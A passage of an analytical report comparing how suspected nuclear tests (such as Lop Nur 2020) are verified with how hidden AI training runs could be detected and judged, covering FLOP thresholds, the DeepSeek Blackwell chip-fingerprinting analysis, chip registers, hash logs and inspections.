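Floyd said in a CTBTO announcement that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground". This is true of an explosion of hundreds of tonnes that left a cavity, but less true of hydronuclear tests, which inspectors might not be able to tell from permitted subcritical experiments even on site.

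### Openness without the treaty

Daryl Kimball recalled in remarks for the Arms Control Association that in 2005 a group of non-governmental experts recommended that the nuclear powers take voluntary steps at their test sites to show that they were not testing, and that some governments dismissed this as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Her plan would cover only experiments that a state declared, but it would address the charge against Russia more directly than any seismic station could.

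The main account of the US–China talks is a Wall Street Journal report of 24 September 2026. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), officials met on the margins of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed China to respond to the charge about Lop Nur. They proposed new checks, including radiation sensors and seismic instruments, and advance notice of ballistic missile launches. Govorit Moskva's *WSJ* adds that the talks were about reducing risks and verifying compliance, not an arms control agreement, and that China denied the charge.

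The second-hand summaries disagree about whether the alleged tests involved a chain reaction. Interfax's *WSJ узнала о тайных консультациях США и КНР* describes tests without the chain reaction of a nuclear detonation, which would be lawful. This is probably a garbled paraphrase, because American officials had publicly accused China of supercritical tests. Another round of talks was due in October, but neither government appears to have said what came of it.

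Seismic sensors near Lop Nur would have made the June 2020 event much easier to interpret. Even if waves weakened only in proportion to distance, and they usually weaken faster, a sensor 30 kilometres from the source would have recorded them at least 25 times more strongly than the Makanchi station, which is about 780 kilometres from the known test site and farther from the two locations the CTBTO estimated. The signals from the two events, 12 seconds apart, overlapped at Makanchi. At 30 kilometres they would have been separate, because S waves arrive only about four seconds after P waves, so both sets of waves from the first event would have arrived before any from the second.

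China may already have such recordings, as it did for the North Korean tremor of May 2010, and could publish them. Other governments would suspect that officials had edited the data, but they could partly check it. The recordings should show the magnitude 4.1 earthquake that struck the region 80 minutes after the suspected test, at the right times and strengths for its known location. A match would confirm the stations' clocks and sensitivity, though someone could still have altered the data for the minute around 09:18.

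Close recordings could probably settle whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion, but they could not show whether an explosion was nuclear. That is presumably why the American proposal also includes radiation sensors.

### An imitation test in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), a Reuters report, says the explosion also involved radiotracers, radioactive substances that can be tracked as they spread. The data will help check models and improve the algorithms that detect nuclear explosions. Scripps News put the charge at 16 tons. According to the Russian news site 72news, an American official named Napoli said it went off in an artificial chamber 300 metres underground.

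Napoli explained that scientists know how to record the baseline signal from a charge in direct contact with rock well. Comparing the chamber's signal with that baseline shows how much the chamber muffled the blast. By the National Research Council's formula for Nevada, with a slope of 1.0, a 16-tonne charge packed against the rock would register at about magnitude 2.3. A decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1.0. The waves would then be about 60 to 120 times weaker than those from the June 2020 event, so only nearby instruments would record them clearly.

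A measured decoupling factor for an artificial chamber could help narrow the range of possible yields for June 2020. But the Nevada tunnel is in soft volcanic rock, while Lop Nur is granite, so the factor would not transfer exactly. The experiment also won't help decide whether an explosion at Lop Nur was nuclear, because it used a chemical charge instead of a bomb.

### Using neutrinos to rule out fission

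A foreign government could also suspect that one of the large explosions in Nevada was nuclear. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) calculates whether a detector could prove that it was not. The NNSA, which sets off these explosions, paid for the study.

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Fission products emit them as they decay, roughly 10²⁴ per kilotonne of fission yield. A few hit hydrogen nuclei in a tank of water or other hydrogen-rich material, and each hit produces a positron and a neutron that light sensors can detect. Nearly half of these hits would occur within ten seconds of the explosion.

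If the detector registers nothing in those ten seconds, the scientists can set an upper limit on the fission yield. When the expected number of hits is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which is 5 percent for λ = 3. The scientists can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the yield was below the amount that would produce three hits on average. The method also needs a detector with less than one false signal every 200 seconds, and several existing detectors meet that standard.

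The number of hits grows with the detector's mass and the yield, and falls with the square of the distance. Several of the paper's examples fit a rough rule:

detector mass ≈ 0.25 × distance² ÷ yield

with mass and yield in tonnes and distance in metres. A 10-tonne detector 20 metres away could show that a 10-tonne explosion was not entirely fission. For the 16-tonne charge of September 2026, a detector 100 metres away would need a mass of about 160 tonnes.

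Showing that an explosion contained almost no fission is much harder. To prove that fission supplied less than 1 percent of a 10-tonne explosion, the team would need a detector of one to a few thousand tonnes about 10 metres away. The team estimates that the blast would crack rock out to 17 metres, so engineers would have to protect the detector inside the fractured zone.

An antineutrino detector 100 kilometres away would need more than a million tonnes of active mass to detect even a one-kilotonne explosion. Hyper-Kamiokande, the largest suitable detector under construction, will have less than 200,000. Antineutrino detectors also couldn't confirm that an experiment was subcritical. Excluding a yield of one kilogram would take about 500,000 tonnes, and the yield that separates subcritical from supercritical experiments can be below one gram.

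The main advantage of neutrino detection is privacy, because the detector can be completely separate from the explosion and reveal nothing about the device's design. But the method works only if the host lets someone build the detector beforehand and announces the time of the blast. No one has yet detected neutrinos from a nuclear explosion, so estimates of the signal come from simulations.

### Measuring the debris months later

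Inspectors may be able to estimate the yield of a tiny test long afterwards. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* examines experiments inside a steel vessel, like those Russia is accused of conducting. After such an experiment, the vessel contains plutonium and fission products, whose gamma rays pass through the wall. A detector 20 centimetres from the vessel counts these gamma rays for up to a day and sorts them by energy, and each isotope produces peaks at known energies.

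The more fission there was, the higher the fission-product peaks are relative to those of plutonium. In simplified form, each ratio follows

ratio = S × D × (r₀ + k × Y/m)

where Y is the yield, m the mass of plutonium and k a known constant. S is the effect of the steel and D the decay since the test. The term r₀ covers fission products that were in the plutonium beforehand, since some of its nuclei split spontaneously. Inspectors would know k but might not know S, D, r₀ or m. One ratio is therefore not enough, but isotopes decay at different rates and gamma rays of different energies penetrate steel differently, so many ratios together narrow the possibilities.

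The team simulated 66 million spectra, as measured 30 to 365 days after a test, with vessel walls 3 to 8 centimetres thick and 0.15 to 3 kilograms of plutonium. It calculated 82 ratios from each spectrum and used them to train machine learning models. One model classifies whether the yield was above a chosen limit, and another estimates the yield. For yields from 1 gram to 100 kilograms of TNT, the estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average.

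The model most often misjudged whether a test exceeded the limit when the yield was close to it. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the model wrongly cleared 2 percent of tests of 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 percent of tests of 9 kilograms. Inspectors could reduce false accusations by flagging only results well above the limit, but they would then miss more small violations.

These error rates are probably optimistic. The team had no spectra from real tests, and it left out the simulated cases in which the plutonium peak was too faint to detect. It used only ten plutonium masses and two starting shapes, and the models did badly on cases outside their training range. Unless inspectors had sealed the vessel before the experiment, a dishonest host could also make the yield look smaller by adding fresh plutonium to the debris, because the ratio depends on yield divided by plutonium mass.

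The larger difficulty is that the zero-yield standard depends on whether the chain reaction was supercritical, which gamma rays can't always show because they depend on the yield. A test that yielded more than a few tens of grams must have been supercritical. Below that, the same yield could come from a lawful subcritical experiment or a banned supercritical one. The paper suggests that a limit on yield, perhaps around one gram, might be easier to verify than the current standard. But governments would have to tolerate tiny supercritical tests and reopen a question that the CTBT's negotiators settled only with difficulty.

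### What could still be found out about the five cases

Even if the CTBT entered into force, it would probably not allow inspections of these cases, because inspections are meant to establish whether a state has violated the treaty, and these events would have happened before it took effect. Any visit would need the suspected state's consent. The short-lived gases, aftershocks and neutrinos are gone in every case, and new sensors could only record future events. The table lists the methods that might still help.

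| Case | Cavity search and drilling | Gamma rays from a test vessel | The suspected state's own seismic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela, 1979 | No, the flash was in the open air | No | No |
| Kara Sea, 1997 | Not needed | Only for the separate experiments on land | Could confirm an earthquake |
| North Korea, 2010 | Possible | No known vessel | Could reveal or rule out a muffled explosion |
| Russia, 2019 | Probably nothing to find | Possible if Russia kept the vessels | Unlikely to help |
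| China, 2020 | Possible if someone can find the place | Only if the test took place in a vessel | Could separate an earthquake from an explosion |

Gamma rays would be most useful in the Russian case. If Russia kept the vessels from its experiments since 1996, caesium-137 should still be inside. But inspectors could not use the published models, which rely heavily on niobium-95 and ruthenium-106 for small yields. Niobium-95 from 2018 would have decayed away by now, and less than 1 percent of the ruthenium-106 would remain. Scientists would have to train new models for older debris, and a result of a few grams might still be ambiguous.

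The declared tests of 2006 to 2017 left fission products at the North Korean site, so a drill would have to reach the right cavity to find any evidence of a test in 2010. Finding the right tunnel might require North Korean records.

China has the best chance of clearing itself. If the June 2020 tremor was a nuclear test, about 86 percent of the caesium-137 it produced would still be in the rock. If it was a chemical explosion, China could let visitors take samples from the chamber, provided no earlier nuclear test had taken place there. A clean chamber would convince sceptics only if they could confirm that the tremor came from it, which would again require seismic records from nearby stations. If the tremor was an earthquake, there would be no chamber, and those records would be China's best evidence.

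## What would the evidence of a hidden AI training run look like?

No treaty limits how AI developers train their models, so a government that hid a training run today wouldn't break an international promise like the test ban. The existing rules are European or American and are based on FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. They allow runs of any size but impose duties on developers whose models pass a threshold.

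The lower threshold is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission, which is reviewing that figure. California's law, signed in September 2025, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes both the original run and later refinement of the model. A company that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the original run and 5 × 10²⁵ on refinement would therefore exceed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the act, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks, so the threshold is only a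 rough guide to danger.

Some people in the industry want to go further. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. For now, a "hidden run" would be one that either breached some future agreement or went unreported in violation of laws like the EU's.

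### The size of a run

The number of chips needed for a run follows from the chips' speed and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable working speed. At that speed, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would take about 32,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would draw about 42 MW. If the chips reached only 35 percent of their peak speed, the run would need about 37,000 chips and 48 MW. Cooling the building would add to either power figure.

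A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same 90 days would need only some 3,200 chips and 4 MW.

The largest AI sites are much bigger than either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that the biggest one in operation, Colossus 2, had a capacity of 946 MW. H100s using all of that power could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. No operator would give a whole site to one such run, but the calculation shows that it would be hard to tell from a site's total power use whether the run took place.

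The power needed for a given number of FLOP also falls each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, the 42 MW run would need about 10 MW. Test-ban monitors don't face a similar decline, because a 500-tonne explosion still produces as strong a seismic signal as it did in 1996.

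### Signs of a run and their innocent explanations

Seismologists have to notice, locate and classify a tremor before anyone can prove it was nuclear. With AI, a big data centre is often easy to notice and locate, but it is hard to find out what its computers did.

Cooling equipment is what mainly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings when seen from above, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite or aerial images, including infrared images that show heat, with inspections of suspect sites. Electricity grid records could also show an unexplained demand of tens of megawatts. But running a finished model for customers uses the same chips as training and also produces heat, and a cloud company, a weather service or a cryptocurrency miner might have equally large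 cooling systems.

An unlisted data centre is not suspicious in itself, because public lists are very incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had traced the owners of 15.7 million, leaving 4.5 million without a traced owner. Those 4.5 million would be enough for 140 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100-class chips, though most of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work.

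Purchases of chips and other specialised data-centre parts are a second source of evidence, because suppliers' records could show where the equipment went. Customs data can also help. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* (2026) describes an Epoch AI analysis of trade between Malaysia and China from April 2024 to June 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million worth leaving for China, although the two countries reported similar quantities. Epoch AI found this consistent with smugglers declaring AI servers as ordinary computers, and estimated that the trade could have carried computing power equal to 150,000 H100s. It cautioned that customs data alone did not prove smuggling. Two customs offices can value the same goods differently for reasons unrelated to smuggling,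 and a buyer may want the chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

Employees could know what a group of chips was used for, which satellites and invoices don't reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities, and rates such sources as usable within a year. An honest witness can still be wrong. An engineer who sees thousands of chips working for months may mistake a series of separate experiments for one large run, and few employees would know the total FLOP. A dismissed employee may also have a grudge.

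The last sign is a model that performs much better than expected from the computing power its developer declared. The developer may have used more than it admitted, or it may have found better methods or data. It may also have used distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation may break the stronger model's terms of use, but it would explain the performance without a large secret run.

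Several of these signs, like the clues about Lop Nur, can share one innocent cause. A company that builds a large data centre for its customers will also buy chips, use a lot of power and employ people who talk about it.

### Why outsiders can't count the FLOP of public models

Outsiders have trouble measuring training runs even when nobody hides them. The standard estimate for the main stage of training is

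FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many recent models is only some of them.

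The formula works well if a developer publishes both numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Developers of the leading closed models generally publish neither number. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it had to rely on indirect signs because OpenAI had released no FLOP count for either model. The same problem applies to the closed models of 2026. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The compute used in that stage depends on the number and length of the model's attempts, and it counts under California's law.

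Anyone who claimed that a closed model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rely on an estimate that the developer could easily dispute and outsiders could not check.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The closest thing so far to an accusation of a hidden training run is the claim that DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, used chips the United States does not allow China to buy. That claim is about export rules rather than the size of a run.

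The argument began with V3, released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model that followed in January 2025. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about $6 million. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market after the American restrictions of October 2022, and Washington restricted that chip too in 2023. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put V3's cost at 1 to 10 percent of that of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, DeepSeek later said R1 had cost $294,000 and was trained mainly on H800s. That sum covered only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

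Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips. He gave no proof. His number and DeepSeek's could both be right, because DeepSeek counted only the chips used for one model's final training run, while Wang was referring to all the chips the company had.

In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips had supposedly passed inspection in data centres in other countries before someone took them apart and shipped them to China. PhoneArena put the number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation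 and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but that it would pursue any tip. PhoneArena also wrote, without naming a source, that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

The American government made a similar accusation two months later. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India, quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips, and thought the model also relied on distillation from American models. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese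 embassy objected to Washington's "overstretching the concept of national security", and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the circumstances.

At that point, outsiders had only an official's word and a few press reports, much as with the 2019 charge against Russia. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and in November 2026 a researcher used them to test part of the newer charge.

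### Reading the hardware from the weights

In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, both released in April 2026, and four models from other Chinese companies.

Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers. PyTorch divides this work among parallel workers on a chip, and the number of workers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81.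 The arrangement of the numbers therefore depends on the type of chip.

Training later changes most of the weights, but the rows for symbols that never appeared in the training data can keep their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced these surviving values. Such a large search will produce accidental matches, so he tested his results on weights he had left out of it. He calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

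He then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report, training had partly altered 8 of the others, and 16 still matched closely. An H100 reproduced the surviving numbers of the older V3 but none of the selected V4-Flash rows, and the B300 could not reproduce V3's numbers. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Twenty-four successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent, so the exact reproduction on a physical chip is the stronger evidence.

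DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X with about half of its processing units switched off. Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently, and V4-Flash contained 377 surviving values where the two would give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not make this distinction for V4-Pro or the other four models, but thought AMD very unlikely because every chip that set up the model would have needed the same unusual configuration. The United States also restricts exports of those AMD chips to China.

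It is hard to doubt that someone created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell chip. The evidence about the training itself is weaker. A company could set up a model on one machine and train it on others, although DePue thinks it more likely that the same kind of chip did both. Nor can anyone tell from the weights where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (2026), mentions that Chinese companies often use data centres abroad, which need not break the law. Kasanmascheff notes that American licence rules can also cover chips exported to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so renting and owning might have different legal consequences.

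DePue's work supports the February charge's claim about Blackwells, but nobody has published evidence for the site in Inner Mongolia. The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs was wrong about the patterns DePue found in the two April models. He found no such pattern in a later model, V4.1-Flash, but that doesn't show that anyone erased one. His method fails whenever training overwrites the starting values or the developer uses different software.

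### How much compute DeepSeek used

DePue's estimates of scale are much rougher than his identification of the chips. He calculated each run's FLOP with the standard formula and assumed the chips ran at 35 percent of peak speed, usually for two to three months. For V3, this gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

| Blackwell chips needed | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
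|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1,000 to 1,500 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Lowest and highest plausible number | 250 and 4,500 | 750 and 6,000 |

Press accounts of the same study give larger numbers. The Russian report gives 3,000 chips for V4-Pro, and Barik gives about 12,000 for five runs by the four companies. The best estimates in Unemployment Labs' own table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. DePue apparently revised the calculation around the time of publication.

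At a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each Blackwell chip, the table's estimate for V4-Pro corresponds to a little over 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the US threshold, and too close to the EU threshold to tell whether the model exceeds it. The run would have drawn only a few megawatts, so a satellite would have had little chance of distinguishing it from ordinary computing.

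Few people have checked DePue's work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, relays his statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had verified the results. By 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Anyone with the right hardware could do so, because the weights are public. The developer of a hidden run would probably keep its weights private, and outsiders could not then repeat the tests.

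DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the November analysis. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous month, testified before two committees of the US House of Representatives. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member, said afterwards that Huang had admitted for the first time that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to Hindustan Times' *China says 'not aware of specifics'* (2026). The reported admission makes Nvidia's dismissal of the smuggling reports a year earlier look weaker, but it concerned smuggling in general and did not establish whose chips DeepSeek used to train its models.

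## How could an accusation of a hidden training run be judged?

No institution could rule on such an accusation today. Will DePue's test of DeepSeek's models needed published weights, which a secret model would not have. Researchers have been proposing ways to check limits on AI training since 2023, but no one has used them in a real dispute, so the only way to test them is on an invented one.

### An invented dispute

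Ardania and Belvia, two imaginary rivals, have agreed that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each must also declare every site that holds more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. In March, Ardania's analysts notice that a building missing from Belvia's list has begun to draw 45 megawatts, up from 3. The increase could power about 32,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in 90 days. In May, a cooling technician tells an Ardanian diplomat that thousands of AI chips in the building have been working on one model since the spring.

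Ardania is now in the position the CIA was in in August 1997, with two clues, the power rise and the technician's claim, that seem to explain each other. The power rise has many possible causes. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, telephone exchanges and chemical plants also draw steady power day and night, and 335 to 1,325 labelled data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The technician may be right about the chips but is very unlikely to know how many FLOP they performed.

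Suppose the analysts initially thought a hidden run was 10 percent likely. They think the power rise is four times as likely with a hidden run as without one, which raises the probability to 31 percent. They think the technician's story is three times as likely, which raises it to 57 percent. If the technician only guessed from the new cooling equipment, his story adds no evidence beyond the power rise, and the probability should stay at 31 percent.

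Ardania privately asks Belvia about the building, as the State Department did when it summoned the Russian ambassador over the Kara Sea tremor. Three weeks later, Belvia replies that the building houses weather computers and fewer than 10,000 AI chips.

A week later an Ardanian newspaper publishes the story, as The Washington Times did in 1997. Officials who had written "probably" now say that Belvia "has trained" an illegal model, the same change that the DIA made to its charge against Russia in 2019. The article mentions an insider, and so few technicians had access that Belvia can work out who talked. Ardania has exposed its source without publishing anything that outsiders can check.

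Belvia calls the charge groundless, as China did in February 2026. Belvia might believe this, since a company could have rented the building and misled the government about its work. Belvia might also count computation differently from Ardania, treating two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP as separate even though the second continued from the first. Russia and China may likewise read the test ban differently from the United States.

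Outside experts then divide as they did over Lop Nur, although they agree on every measurement. One institute points out that the building's heat never varies, and argues that a computer centre serving customers would cool down at night. Another replies that weather centres also run day and night.

Finally, Ardania demands access to the building, much as American officials pressed China to accept sensors in 2026. Belvia refuses because its army also uses the building. The refusal proves little, as Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors proved little in 2003.

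### Counting the chips

If a register of chips had existed, Ardania could have asked for something better than a tour of the building. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and seven of them include a register, among them a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. A register is feasible because so few companies make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record every chip at the factory and later ask its owner to show it.

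Suppose the register lists a million chips in Belvia, and the secret building holds 32,000 of them, or 3.2 percent. Inspectors pick 100 at random and ask to see them at once in their declared places. There is a 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, chance that none of the 100 is missing. If Belvia can show all of them, the analysts' estimate should fall from 57 percent to 5 percent.

That result assumes that a hidden run would use registered chips. If there is an even chance that Belvia would use smuggled chips or ones older than the register, the probability falls only to 41 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million advanced chips would already be unaccounted for worldwide, even after a serious effort to trace their owners.

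The register reveals little secret information because it lists serial numbers and locations. It is also weak proof of guilt, since a chip may be missing because it broke or its owner resold it. Several missing chips would justify a search but would not show what anyone had computed.

The lower the limit on training compute, the more detection depends on a register. Two of the eight proposals would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets the limit at 10²⁴. A run of that size needs about 320 chips and 0.4 megawatts for 90 days. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, but a classifier that found every site above that size in its sample missed all four below it. A run just over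 the MIRI limit would not have caused the rise in power use that Ardania noticed.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could also try to hide a larger site by putting the data centre inside a power plant, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or buying parts through shell companies.

### Sealed logs and repeated calculations

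*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and detailed proposal for finding out what the chips did. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes completely if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data. The chip would store the hash in a log that its owner could not alter. The owner would keep a full record of every run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors read a hash from a chip, the owner would have to show which recorded run had produced it.

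Since a single chip can expose a run, inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. If chips make an entry every ten days on average, 95 percent of those in a run will have made at least one within a month. Suppose 32,000 of Belvia's million chips kept working on a run for a month after it passed the limit. A random sample of 100 chips would include at least one with an incriminating entry about 95 percent of the time.

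Entries from before the run passed the limit are not evidence of a violation, because Belvia could have stopped there. Shavit's method is therefore guaranteed to catch only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, but inspectors could make up for this by setting the threshold at half the legal limit. He calculated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips, so roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed.

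Belvia's weather story exposes a weakness in this scheme. AI chips also run climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training, so he would exempt some chips from logging. The MIRI draft discusses restricting how precisely a chip can calculate. That might help, because weather models generally need more precise arithmetic than AI training.

An owner could also invent the record. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments of it on their own chips and check that they got nearly the same weights. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training. If Belvia had faked a tenth of a record, 30 random segments would include at least one fake 96 percent of the time. A skilled cheat might still produce false segments that pass, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, calls for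 further tests.

Rerunning declared jobs cannot reveal undeclared ones. To detect those, Baker and colleagues propose putting power sensors on the chips. If the declared jobs explain only 60 percent of the electricity the chips used, the owner has to account for the rest. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip, which means millions of sensors.

Belvia might be able to allow these checks without handing over its data and weights if they were run in a sealed computer room, as the RAND paper proposes. Inspectors would supply and guard the chips, so they could trust the result. The accused state would control everything that leaves the room, so it could limit the output to a single yes or no. In principle, the checks could show that a state is guilty without exposing its trade or military secrets. Nobody has built such a room for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues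 say that many of the technologies still need development, as well as testing by people who try to defeat them.

Belvia could use the same method to clear itself. It could hand over a forecasting program and let inspectors rerun a few days of forecasts and compare the power needed with the 45 megawatts the building drew. Its army's work in the building would also have to go through the sealed room, or the comparison would leave enough power unexplained to hide a training run.

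### Inspectors and informants

All of this depends on someone getting physical access to the chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, which that state may not refuse. No state has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether it would work against a state determined to refuse. Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had already accepted.

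Inspectors could count the AI chips in Belvia's building and read their serial numbers without looking at any data. If they found 4,000 chips comparable to the H100, those chips could have done only about an eighth of the forbidden run in 90 days. This would nearly clear Belvia, unless it had already moved the other chips out. If they found 32,000, they would have proved that Belvia broke its duty to declare the site, whatever the chips had computed. They could then check the chips' logs to see whether Belvia had broken the FLOP limit as well. The test ban has no lesser offence that is as easy to prove.

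Better channels for informants would also have changed what happened. Scher describes a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would add asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a state cannot quietly cut off the people who know most. They would pay rewards only for claims that others had confirmed, because money tempts people to invent violations. With such a channel, the technician could have gone to an international body, which might have kept his name out of Ardania's politics.

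Large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a team of 30, it would be only 26 percent, and people chosen by a security service for their loyalty would probably be less likely to talk. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which reduces the number of possible witnesses. A lack of reports from Belvia's engineers would therefore be only weak evidence of its innocence. A witness with documents could help prove a violation, but the technician's word alone could not.

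### Who would judge, and how sure they would need to be

The proposals cover measurement in much more detail than judgment. *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves open who would run the system and how states would resolve disputes. The MIRI draft gives the task to a technical body with staff from certain member states. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent expert commission to deal quickly with doubtful findings.

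A commission of only Ardanians and Belvians would probably split evenly on important cases. Instead, a technical staff could take measurements and publish its findings, as the CTBTO's does, and a panel that included judges from third states could rule on them.

Baker and colleagues give 90 percent confidence as an example of a level at which inspectors might accept that a state has complied. If the panel also required 90 percent to convict, it could not rule either way on a probability between 10 and 90 percent, such as Ardania's 57 percent. An inspection of the chips would probably move that probability out of the range, but more satellite pictures would not, because they would show the same building and the same heat.

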